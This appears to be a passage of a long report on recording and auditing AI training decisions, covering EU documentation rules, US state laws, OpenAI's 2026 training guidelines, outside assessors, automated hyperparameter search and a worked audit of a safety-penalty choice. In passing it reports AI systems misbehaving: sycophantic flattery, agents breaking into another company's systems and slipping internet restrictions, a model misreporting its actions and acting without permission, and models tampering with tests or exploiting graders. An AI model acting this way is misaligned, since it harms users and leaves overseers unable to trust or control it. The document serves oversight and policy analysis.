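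The GPT-4o case is also evidence against relying on records alone. OpenAI knew its reward signals and had heard its testers' doubts, but it still released the update. Knowing the settings helps only if someone uses that knowledge to choose tests and can delay a launch over the results. After a failure, however, a record makes the cause easier to find, because engineers can undo the recorded changes one at a time and retrain. OpenAI published its explanation a week after the rollout and described it as an early assessment.

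## 2024 onward: laws and laboratories' own rules ask for written reasons

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after users noticed the flattery. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to record their reasons even when nothing has gone wrong. *Annex XI* (2024), the Act's list of required technical documentation, includes "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". Developers must also describe what training optimises for and, where applicable, the relevance of different parameters.

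This wording could cover a lot. A reward signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings is part of what training optimises for. The "parameters" are presumably settings, since nobody could describe the relevance of billions of learned numbers. A developer with a trial history could use functional ANOVA to report each setting's relevance as a percentage. "Assumptions" could include settings that the developer never varied, such as the 3,000-step warmup that distorted the 2020 scaling law. But a developer can list only the assumptions it knows it is making, and Kaplan and colleagues thought their learning-rate schedule hardly mattered.

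### The Model Documentation Form

In July 2025 the European Commission received a Code of Practice that describes one way to meet these duties. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. The code's *Model Documentation Form* divides the documentation into short fields and marks who may see each one.

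| Field | Recommended length or precision | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training process | 400 words | On request | On request | No |
| Decision rationale | 200 words | On request | On request | No |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | 300 words | On request | On request | No |
| How the developer processed data | 300 words | On request | On request | Yes |
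| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | On request | A range only | A range only |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | On request | Order of magnitude only | No |

The AI Office is the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models. It must state a legal basis and a purpose in each request, and may ask only for the fields strictly necessary for its task at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when assessing a high-risk product built on another company's model.

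Firms that build on the model receive the parts of the form intended for them without having to ask, but these contain little about training. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which lists what the firms must receive, begins with the model's intended tasks and the kinds of system it can be built into. A hospital supplier that builds on a model therefore has no right under the form to know why the developer chose a particular refusal threshold. The public cannot see the form, although the Act separately requires a public summary of the training data.

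The field for computation has no separate line for experiments, so a developer could report the final run accurately and leave out the search that preceded it. Casper and colleagues wanted to close this gap in official counts.

### What 200 words can hold

The form's sample answer for the training process is about 80 words. It names the Adam optimizer and describes one pass over a large body of text, then ten passes over human preference data, but it gives no learning rate, batch size or penalty weight. The earlier invented record for a learning rate of 0.0003 is also about 80 words, so length is not the main obstacle, at least for a single setting.

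Safety settings need more explanation, but an entry can still be short. An invented one might read:

> We tried penalty weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 for tampering with tests, in six proxy runs. Before the first run, we decided to use the lowest weight at which tampering fell below 1 per cent of attempts. Only the weight of 2 achieved this. It lowered the share of tasks solved from 61 to 58 per cent, which we accepted because users run the agent on their own files.

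That entry is 67 words long, and the decision-rationale field has room for about three like it. A critic could ask why nobody tried 1.5, or whether 1 per cent is low enough. The developer could also fill the field with a sentence like "We selected reward weights empirically to balance helpfulness and safety, following industry practice." This would meet the form's requirement to describe how and why the developer made a choice, but it contains nothing an official could check.

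Two hundred words is enough to give reasons for the two or three most important choices, but not to record the trial history of a large model. The K2 Team's search for a learning rate and batch size alone had 54 combinations. The form also lets the developer decide which choices are "key", and a developer in 2020 would probably not have listed a warmup. Because the lengths are only recommended, a careful developer could write more, or name the file that contains the full trial history so that officials know what to ask for.

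The form has spaces for a version number and the date of the last update, and the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping it current. If the developer of GPT-4o added the thumbs-up signal to the form when it changed the reward, officials could compare the two versions of the form and see when the signal appeared.

### Safety records, confidentiality and enforcement

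The AI Act sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. A statement by the experts who led the drafting, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, gives OpenAI's o3 as an example. The transparency chapter leaves the documentation of these models to Measure 10.1 of the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

This documentation has to describe the developer's tests and any adaptations of the model, including alignment and fine-tuning. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to track the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. A penalty weight or a data filter's cutoff could fall under either requirement, so these rules cover safety settings more clearly than the general form does. Under the chapter's opening principles, signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out systemic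 risk, so a developer that picks a weaker filter should be able to explain why it is enough.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, drafted a sample safety framework based on the code. The framework lists record keeping and public documentation separately, and it requires safety evaluations to be reproducible. A developer could follow it closely and publish repeatable test results, yet still keep its reasons for training choices in an internal file.

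The information officials obtain through the form falls under Article 78 of the Act, which protects confidential information and trade secrets. Outside researchers therefore cannot dispute the record, and the check depends on how well the AI Office can recognise a badly chosen search space.

Hill reported that the Office could enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. A developer does not have to show those 200 words to anyone outside the company until it is required to produce the form.

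### Three American state laws

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) as a way to generate evidence about risks while the technology is still changing quickly. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain powers to verify what they say. Companies also report serious incidents.

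This design mostly covers policies, tests and incidents. TensorFeed, an anonymous guide for software developers and a weak source on legal detail, lists what a company must include in the report it has to publish before release: intended uses, types of input and output, restrictions, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment, and the role of any outside evaluator. A company could complete every item without giving any training settings. A penalty weight might appear in the risk assessment if the company relied on it as a safeguard, but the company would decide how much to disclose.

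Singer and colleagues say that California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. To the extent that these frameworks follow the California law's design, they also leave training choices to the developer's own policies. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in these policies as an open question for California, so officials might still ask for more detail.

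There is a reasonable case for limiting the law to policies and incidents. A state agency with a small staff can read a policy and investigate an accident more easily than it can judge a reward function, and a law that listed particular settings would soon be out of date. But officials may then learn about a bad setting only after it has done harm, when they would most need a record of it and the developer may not have kept one.

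OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both frontier models under the Californian law and models with systemic risk under the European one. Its risk assessment applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around human oversight. A candidate model that OpenAI trained, tested and discarded would usually fall outside that scope, although a trial history would include it.

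### What to disclose before a run starts

Most of these documents describe a model that already exists. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies also promised to assess risks "before and during training", as appropriate. They would publish how they did so, unless publication increased risk or revealed commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and would share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what a company could share before a large run:

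- when training should start and end
- how much computation it should use
- what the pretraining data contain, such as biological sequences
- how capable the model should be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training
- where the computing clusters are, who owns and powers them, and how large they are
- how the company protects the run against theft and sabotage
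- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Several of these figures constrain each other, so officials could check whether they fit. Suppose a company announces a 90-day run on 100,000 processors, each doing $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second. The total is

$$10^5 \times 4\times10^{14} \times 90 \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.1\times10^{26}$$

operations. If the company also announces 50 trillion tokens of text, the rule $C \approx 6ND$ implies a model that uses about 1 trillion parameters per token. A forecast that the model would be no more capable than a much smaller one would then need explaining. Belfield says that figures that fit together would increase confidence in each of them, while a mismatch should prompt questions.

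This check works on quantities, and none of Belfield's eight items is a learning rate or a penalty weight. Two come close to safety settings, since a description of the data can record whether the developer filtered out hazardous biology, and a monitoring plan can specify the result at which training would stop. Belfield's proposal is most useful here for its timing, because a company that has named its testers and expected risk level in advance cannot quietly change either afterwards. A dated selection rule similarly prevents a developer from fitting the rule to the results, and a developer could deposit a one-page rule for choosing a penalty weight with a government in the same way.

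Belfield answers the complaint about paperwork by pointing out that companies already hold this information and that compiling it would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. For security, the company could tell the public only whether its protection is sufficient and give the government the details. Commercial secrets are harder to handle because start dates and computing budgets hint at release dates and costs. For most such items, Belfield says only that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. The proposal leaves open who would decide, and a company left to decide for itself would probably publish less than its government would like.

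### OpenAI's rules for starting a training run

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and also held back its largest planned run. OpenAI said that the new security standards were very costly and delayed its research. In September, it again paused work on its most capable models after an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

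On 29 September OpenAI published its guidelines for reinforcement learning, which cover penalties, graders, and who should approve a run and on what evidence. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, developers should submit a structured safety case before frontier reinforcement learning begins. Several senior executives, such as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review it, and each can veto the run.

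This differs from OpenAI's earlier arrangement. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversaw the decisions. A head of safety who was overruled had no formal way to stop a release, whereas one with a veto could prevent the training run from starting.

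Giving several executives a veto stops more unsafe runs but also blocks more safe ones. If each of three executives independently had an even chance of spotting an unsafe run, all three would approve it only one time in eight. If each wrongly rejected a safe run 10 per cent of the time, together they would block 27 per cent of safe runs. The executives would not be independent, however, because they would all read the same safety case, and their vetoes would depend on how complete and accurate it was. If the training team left out a failed trial, all three could miss the problem.

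The guidelines also make these executives accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and recommend that performance reviews consider both. This gives them a reason to read the safety case closely, but it could also tempt them to understate incidents, which is one argument for records they cannot edit.

The guidelines recommend that AI agents and staff review the training datasets. A useful record of that review would include how many tasks they examined, how many they removed and why. The Indian Express reports that developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set *blocking thresholds*, which are results at which work must stop.

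A blocking threshold needs as careful a record as a penalty weight. Suppose a developer blocks any model that shows awareness of the test in more than 5 per cent of 200 transcripts. A model with a true rate of 6 per cent would still pass by luck about one time in three. If the developer tested three saved versions with that rate and kept one that passed, the chance that at least one would pass is about 70 per cent. The record should therefore give the threshold, the date the developer set it and the number of attempts.

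Developers should keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage. They should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, for example as a grader or as a source of training data for another model. If a configuration lists only "grader: model X", tracing X's use as a grader also requires a list of the runs in which it had that role.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects them to change. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi, who often criticises the company, doubts that they would be enough but thinks that implementing them fully would be a great improvement.

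### What OpenAI says it does now

In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that this slowed its releases. Its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording does not specify which decisions these bodies see. To check whether the vetoes work, an outsider would need a list of proposed runs, the executives who reviewed each one, and any objections.

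Some evidence suggests that the company's reviews can stop a product. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave less honest accounts of its actions than its predecessor and was more likely to act without permission. The decision concerned the model's release, not whether to start a training run. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base model. Their records should include Astra, because engineers will presumably have chosen new settings partly in response to it.

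### Thresholds that outsiders cannot check

At the end of November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before a model passed a set capability level, the company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the news site TechCrunch, says OpenAI wants to base these levels on *perplexity* and other tests.

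Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is a different way of writing the loss $L$, the average error per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model with a perplexity of 5 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time, which thezvi called an excellent sign. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

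One reason is that laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total error of 200. If the first laboratory splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second splits it into 125, the first model has a loss of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has a loss of 1.6 and a perplexity of 5.0. The second model looks better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

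OpenAI measured perplexity on its internal code, as it had for the GPT-4 loss forecast, so outsiders cannot verify the figures. Private text has the advantage that a model is less likely to have seen it during training. An assessor inside OpenAI could repeat the measurement on OpenAI's models, but would need another laboratory's cooperation to test that laboratory's models. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could hold a secret text for all of them.

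Pachocki also concedes that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A laboratory could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable while hardly changing its perplexity. A threshold based on perplexity alone would miss the kind of training that OpenAI's September guidelines are about.

### Outside assessors

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to what the companies' own risk teams have. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By the end of November both companies had begun doing this, on different terms.

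Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators get less, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish.

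| Company | Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Lowest tier of access |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
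| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of this work comes close to checking training choices. Apollo's work on training incentives should lead it to examine reward signals and what graders could see. METR will sample saved versions and transcripts from OpenAI's largest run. Transluce will receive documents from OpenAI's safety cases, so at least one outside organization will read some of OpenAI's written reasons.

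METR's access at Anthropic excluded architecture, which limits such checks. Under μP, the learning rate for hidden layers depends on the ratio between the widths of the small and the large model, so an assessor who does not know the widths cannot recalculate it. Most safety settings, such as the size of a penalty for tampering, can be judged without the widths.

Architecture can also be a safety question. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and say they had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand. If they are right, assessors need some of the information that companies most want to protect.

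Redaction causes similar conflict. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share from an earlier pilot. In September Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo said that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. Laboratories answer that a leaked design could help competitors and attackers. Letting an assessor describe the effect of each redaction, as Apollo and METR may do, is a sensible compromise, though readers still have to trust the assessor's description.

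Chiodo also thinks that auditors need above all to talk to staff, because an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. OpenAI's terms are strictest on this point. The assessors can speak only to certain employees and have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The reason for a training choice may exist only in a message or in someone's memory, so these limits could keep the assessors from finding it.

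The three dismissed researchers see OpenAI's terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised access like an employee's. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It has planned a second, longer assessment with Transluce for early 2027 that will include access to more models.

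Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among employees was likely to lead to "cultural capture", where auditors come to share the company's outlook. Financial ties could have a similar effect. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so an assessor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to avoid offending them. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire refused. A regulator could weaken these financial ties by choosing the assessors and paying them from a levy on developers, but it would first have to find people with the right skills.

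thezvi also points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices. An assessor could therefore find a dangerous reward signal without learning whether an executive had objected to it before the run. A court might get further. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that no voluntary agreement covers.

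## 2025–2026: whether automated configuration can make the choices auditable

When an assessor inside a laboratory asks why the developer chose a penalty weight, staff may have to piece the answer together from messages and memory. A developer who uses a tuning program to make this choice must specify what to vary, how many trials to run and what counts as a better result. Programs such as SMAC and Hyperband also record each trial as they run. Researchers have since used language models to propose trials. This might reduce the number of trials needed, because the models' training data includes a great deal of text about learning rates.

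### Language models that propose configurations

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) released LLMTuna, a tuning program with two main commands, in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*. *Suggest* sends a language model the search space, a summary of the training code and all trials so far in order, with their scores. The model must reply in a fixed format with a value for every setting. The researchers' software trains a network with those values, and *observe* adds the configuration and its score to the history. A search ends after 30 trials, or sooner if five proposals in a row fail to improve the best score by more than 0.001. The score is bits per byte, a form of the loss that does not depend on how a laboratory divides text into tokens.

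LLMTuna used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose settings. In a comparison on one experiment, it reached a score of 0.9780 at its tenth trial. Optuna, a widely used tuning library, reached 0.9808 at its twenty-second trial, a difference of only 0.3 per cent, and did not improve in the remaining eight trials. The instructions to Claude also stated that three of the eight settings matter most, a hint that Optuna could not use, so the comparison does not separate what the language model already knew from what the researchers told it.

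In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to use results from low-compute runs to configure high-compute ones. They first collected the results of more than a million GPU-hours of runs in a lookup table, which gives the score of a proposed configuration within seconds. The table covers four tasks: choosing a network's shape, pretraining settings, reinforcement learning settings and data mixture. During training, the model received the best configurations from the lowest-compute runs and had to find good ones for medium-compute runs. In the test, it received results from the medium-compute runs and had one to five attempts at configuring the high-compute ones.

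Guo and colleagues measure *regret*, the gap between the best configuration the model found and the best one known, as a share of the gap between the best and worst known. If the losses in the table ran from 2.0 to 3.0, a regret of 0.035 would mean a loss of 2.035. Average regret fell from 0.247 before training to 0.035 after. The model was tested on experiments whose results were already in the table, but a laboratory planning a final run has no such table at full scale.

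A language model can also help with a search without proposing the settings itself. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Language-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Efficient LoRA Hyperparameter Search*, tuned LoRA, a method that adapts a large model by training small added matrices while the original parameters stay fixed. They searched over five settings with 45,360 possible combinations. Software describes each combination in a short text that gives every setting's name, value and role, and a language model converts the text into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, the kind of model DeepMind used to tune AlphaGo, predicts scores from these numbers and is used to pick the next trial. Each trial trains on a random tenth of the data, which makes it up to ten times faster. After about 30 trials, the search had found settings that performed over 20 per cent better than standard ones. Because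 each choice follows from a formula, an outsider with the saved models and the random seed could recompute it.

*Staged promotion* selects configurations by written rules, without using a language model. In *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, Chavarro Polania (2026) trained twelve configurations of a small language model for five minutes each on two machines, then trained progressively fewer of them for ten minutes, an hour and twelve hours. Chavarro Polania wrote down each rule for dropping candidates before the next expensive stage began. The eventual winner had the ninth-best average after five minutes, so a rule that kept the best third would have dropped it. It stayed in because the plan reserved a place for the best configuration from an earlier study. The leader after ten minutes finished last among the three finalists. Each stage used new random seeds, so longer training may not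 be the only cause of these changes in ranking.

The procedure took 169.2 GPU-hours. Training all nine of the replicated ten-minute candidates for twelve hours each would have taken 432 GPU-hours, although one of the six that did not reach the last stage might then have performed best.

All of this work is far from frontier scale. Stern and colleagues lacked the compute for a full search for runs above $9\times10^{18}$ operations. GPT-3's training in 2020 took about $3.15\times10^{23}$ operations by the rule $C \approx 6ND$, 35,000 times as many. For their longest runs, with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, Stern and colleagues tuned only the peak learning rates and took the other settings from smaller runs. The experiments in *AutoLLMResearch* go up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens, and a run at both limits would use 1/375 of GPT-3's training compute. Chavarro Polania's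 largest model had 50 million parameters.

### What an automated search leaves behind

The case for using automated search to aid auditing is that nearly everything an auditor needs already exists as data, as with LLMTuna.

| Part of the record | What LLMTuna holds |
|---|---|
| Search space | Type, description and permitted values of every setting |
| Tuning budget | At most 30 trials |
| Selection rule | Lowest bits per byte on validation text, with a stated stopping rule |
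| Trial history | Every configuration and its score, in order |
| Reason | The researchers' instructions to the language model |

Few of the papers that Dodge and colleagues checked gave the number of trials or the search ranges, but a program like LLMTuna needs both to run. A reader who has the search history can also check whether the developer followed its own rules. For example, in the comparison with Optuna, LLMTuna's best score came at trial ten, so the stopping rule should have ended the search by trial fifteen.

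The instructions are useful evidence because they record beliefs that engineers rarely write down. A critic could run functional ANOVA on the trials to check whether the three settings the researchers singled out accounted for most of the variation.

However, some details are easy to lose. Stern and colleagues started some of their larger searches from the history of smaller ones, so the record of such a search is incomplete without the earlier trials. While Guo and colleagues were training their model, their software replaced malformed proposals with the most similar valid configuration, so a log of such a search should hold both versions. Their trained model is harder to audit. LLMTuna's evidence is a list that anyone can read, but part of what Guo and colleagues' model learned from runs that used little compute is in its parameters. An auditor tracing a proposal would need the lookup table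 and the training procedure, and might still not find out where the proposal came from.

### What the log leaves out

People still choose the search space, and a complete log can fail to reveal a bad choice. In their main study, Stern and colleagues tested *pre-pretraining*, in which a model trains on artificial patterns before it sees ordinary text. They first reproduced an earlier 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity. Then they changed the scale of the random starting values for the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), which the earlier work had held constant. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, and the benefit of pre-pretraining disappeared. Even a perfect log of a search that never varied the starting values would not reveal this, so an auditor has to compare the search space with what other developers vary.

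People also choose the objective. *AutoLLMResearch* searches for the settings that give the highest reward, and one of those settings is the weight of the KL penalty. If a weak penalty lets the model exploit faults in the grader, this kind of search will favour a weak penalty, and the log will accurately record that the weakest penalty earned the highest reward.

The reasons for choosing a setting are harder to record than the results. Many language models write an explanation with each proposal, and Guo and colleagues offer these explanations as evidence that their model learned general principles. In one example, the model had to pick a learning rate for a network with 536 million parameters. It wrote that the best rate had been 0.00195 at 268 million parameters and 0.00069 at 429 million, and that larger networks need lower rates. It then wrote that the rate should lie between those two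 values, adjusted slightly upwards because there was more training text, and chose 0.00195.

The choice was good, beating the untrained model's by 0.67 per cent. But 536 million is larger than both earlier sizes, so the stated trend implies a rate below 0.00069, and a slight adjustment would not raise that to 0.00195. The model may have learned in training which values tend to work and then written a plausible explanation.

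An auditor could test a language model's explanation by removing the trial it cites from the history, requesting many new proposals and checking whether they change. That requires access to the same version of the model. An outsider can refit SMAC's random forest, but a hosted model is available only until the company withdraws it. The record should therefore include the model's exact version, its full instructions and its unedited replies.

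A false explanation does limited damage here, because the selection rule picks the configuration with the best score, whatever the program's reason for trying it. Poor reasoning can still leave good configurations untried, but an auditor can look for those gaps in the trial history without consulting the explanations. The auditor cannot tell from the history of small runs whether their ranking would hold at full scale.

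### Overtuning

A long search can also choose a worse configuration than it had already found, because the best of many validation scores is often a lucky one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give this effect a precise definition. Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the configuration with the best validation score after $t$ trials, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be its true error on new data. Overtuning is the gap between the current leader and the best of all leaders so far:

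$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_s)$$

Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 10 per cent, a later leader has 8 per cent and the final leader has 8.5 per cent. Overtuning is then 0.5 percentage points. The search had gained 2 points and lost a quarter of that gain, so its relative overtuning is 0.25. A value above 1 means the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

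Schneider and colleagues calculated overtuning for published trial histories from seven earlier projects. They left out the 38.5 per cent of searches that had hardly improved on their starting point. About 60 per cent of the rest showed no overtuning, roughly 30 per cent lost at least a tenth of their gain, and about 10 per cent ended up worse than they began. One project had almost no overtuning. In two others, more than half of the searches were affected, and over 15 per cent were severely affected.

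They found the most reason for concern where data are scarce, which suggests that safety settings are more vulnerable than learning rates. Stern and colleagues measured their final losses on about 10 million tokens, so chance has very little effect on those figures. A test of harmful behaviour may have only a few hundred cases and a handful of failures, so one failure more or less can change which configuration scores best.

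Earlier experiments that Schneider and colleagues review suggest some remedies. In a study of 118 datasets, Julien-Charles Lévesque found that randomly re-splitting the training and validation data for each trial improved the final choice. Choosing the configuration with the best score predicted by a model, instead of the best raw score, could help further, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo. Holding back extra data just for the final selection made results worse. To detect overtuning, an auditor needs test results for both the winner and the earlier leaders, on data not used in the search.

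### What people want to know before they trust a search

Records of automated tuning are useful only if somebody consults them, and users differ in what they want to see. For *ATMSeer* (2019), Wang, Ming and colleagues interviewed six people who build models. They cared most about which options the program would search, how long it would run and why one model was the best choice. These correspond closely to the search space, tuning budget and selection rule. Users who distrusted a result often gave the program as much time as they could. The researchers' tool displays every model tried and lets the user change the search space during a run, so the log of such a search also has to include what the user changed and when.

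Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, found much less interest in tuning. They showed 20 students the output of a commercial program that had built models for approving loans. Each student also saw a version with one addition, either charts of the data or a diagram of how the program had created new variables. With the addition, average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5, and the number of students willing to put one of the models into use rose from 3 to 16. When the students ranked 27 kinds of information by importance for trust, measures of the models' performance came first, hyperparameter values came second to last, and how the program had tuned them came last.

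An auditor may need a trial history even if these students did not, because an auditor examines a company that benefits from a favourable report. The students were judging a tool for their own use and had no reason to suspect that it was hiding failed trials. The experiment also shows that trust is a poor measure of how good a record is, because the charts and diagrams made students more willing to use the models without making the models any better.

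People who depend on such tools at work do more checking. For *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 of them. Six made their own charts, three checked the results by hand and two followed the training process as it ran. A useful next experiment would be to give auditors several trial histories, one with a planted fault, and count how many auditors find it.

### A worked audit

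In an invented example, a developer has tuned a coding agent's penalty for breaking safety rules and narrowed the choice to three configurations. It runs each on 200 test tasks and counts the tasks solved and the rule violations.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Violations | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 6 | 3.0% | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| B | 61% | 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
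| C | 58% | 1 | 0.5% | 0.0% to 2.8% |

The developer picks A if it selects the configuration with the highest score, but B if it first excludes configurations with an observed violation rate above 2 per cent. Suppose it uses the second rule and reports that its agent "meets our 2 per cent ceiling".

The last column shows that the developer's evidence does not support its claim, so an auditor should object even though the developer followed its rule correctly. If B's true violation rate were 4.3 per cent, one in 40 sets of 200 tests would still produce three violations or fewer. The tests are therefore compatible with a rate twice the ceiling. They also do not show that B exceeds the ceiling, and A's true rate might be below it.

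If the rule had required the upper end of the interval to be below 2 per cent, none of the three configurations would have passed. A configuration with no violations would need 183 tests to meet that requirement. If B's violation rate stayed at 1.5 per cent, it would need roughly 3,000. A's lead over B is two tasks out of 200, which could easily be chance, so the developer gave up little by preferring B.

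To see all this, the auditor needs a record that contains:

- the number of tests and violations for each configuration, since "1.5 per cent" could mean 3 in 200 or 300 in 20,000
- the definition of a violation, and how many violations the grader misses (if it misses a quarter, B's three stand for four)
- the selection rule and its date, including whether the ceiling applies to the observed rate or to the upper end of the interval, and what happens if no configuration passes
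- every other configuration the developer tried, with its results
- whether the developer used these same 200 tests to choose B, in which case B's rate probably looks better than it is
- the results of any later tests on new tasks.

A list of the three configurations and their scores would omit almost all of this. A standard tuning log would too, unless the developer had set the program to record violations as well as scores.

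### Searching with more than one goal

The 2 per cent ceiling is an example of *constrained search*, in which a program looks for the highest score among configurations that satisfy a limit. It does not know in advance which ones do, so it has to predict violations as well as scores. A common method multiplies the expected improvement of a candidate by the probability that it satisfies the limit:

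$$\text{value}(\lambda) = EI(\lambda) \times P\big(\text{violation rate}(\lambda) \le 2\%\big)$$

A candidate with an expected improvement of 2 points and a 30 per cent chance of satisfying the limit has a value of 0.6 (2 × 0.3). Another with an expected improvement of 1 point and an 80 per cent chance has a value of 0.8, so the program tests that one next. The formula is only for choosing what to test, so the developer still needs a separate rule for how much evidence the final choice requires.

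*Multi-objective search* looks for the *Pareto front* without setting a limit in advance. The front is the set of configurations that no other configuration beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. A, B and C are all on the front, because each step towards fewer violations lowers the score. A fourth configuration that solved 57 per cent of tasks with four violations would not be, since B is better on both measures. Somebody then has to choose from the front, which shows how much each reduction in violations lowers the score. Moving from A to B loses 1 point for three fewer violations, and moving from B to C loses 3 points for two fewer.

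A third approach combines both measures in one number, such as the score minus $w$ points for each percentage point of violations. The totals are $62 - 3w$ for A, $61 - 1.5w$ for B and $58 - 0.5w$ for C. A has the highest total if $w$ is below 0.67, B if it is between 0.67 and 3, and C if it is above 3. A weighted total can miss reasonable compromises. If B had solved 59 per cent of the tasks instead of 61, it would still be on the front and would still win under the 2 per cent ceiling, but it would not have the highest total for any value of $w$.

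A ceiling is the easiest of these for an auditor to check, because it is one number with a date. A weight needs more explanation, since few people could say why a violation should subtract 2 points rather than 4. The front is the most useful to critics, because they can see which alternatives the developer had and argue for a different one.

The network-shape task in *AutoLLMResearch* involves a similar trade-off between how well a network predicts text and how much computation it uses. Before training, the language model chose the narrowest of three widths. Afterwards it chose the middle one, explaining that a balanced value avoids the drawbacks of both extremes. Its results improved, but this kind of explanation would not help an auditor much, because it does not specify how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in computation.

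### Checking that the record is true

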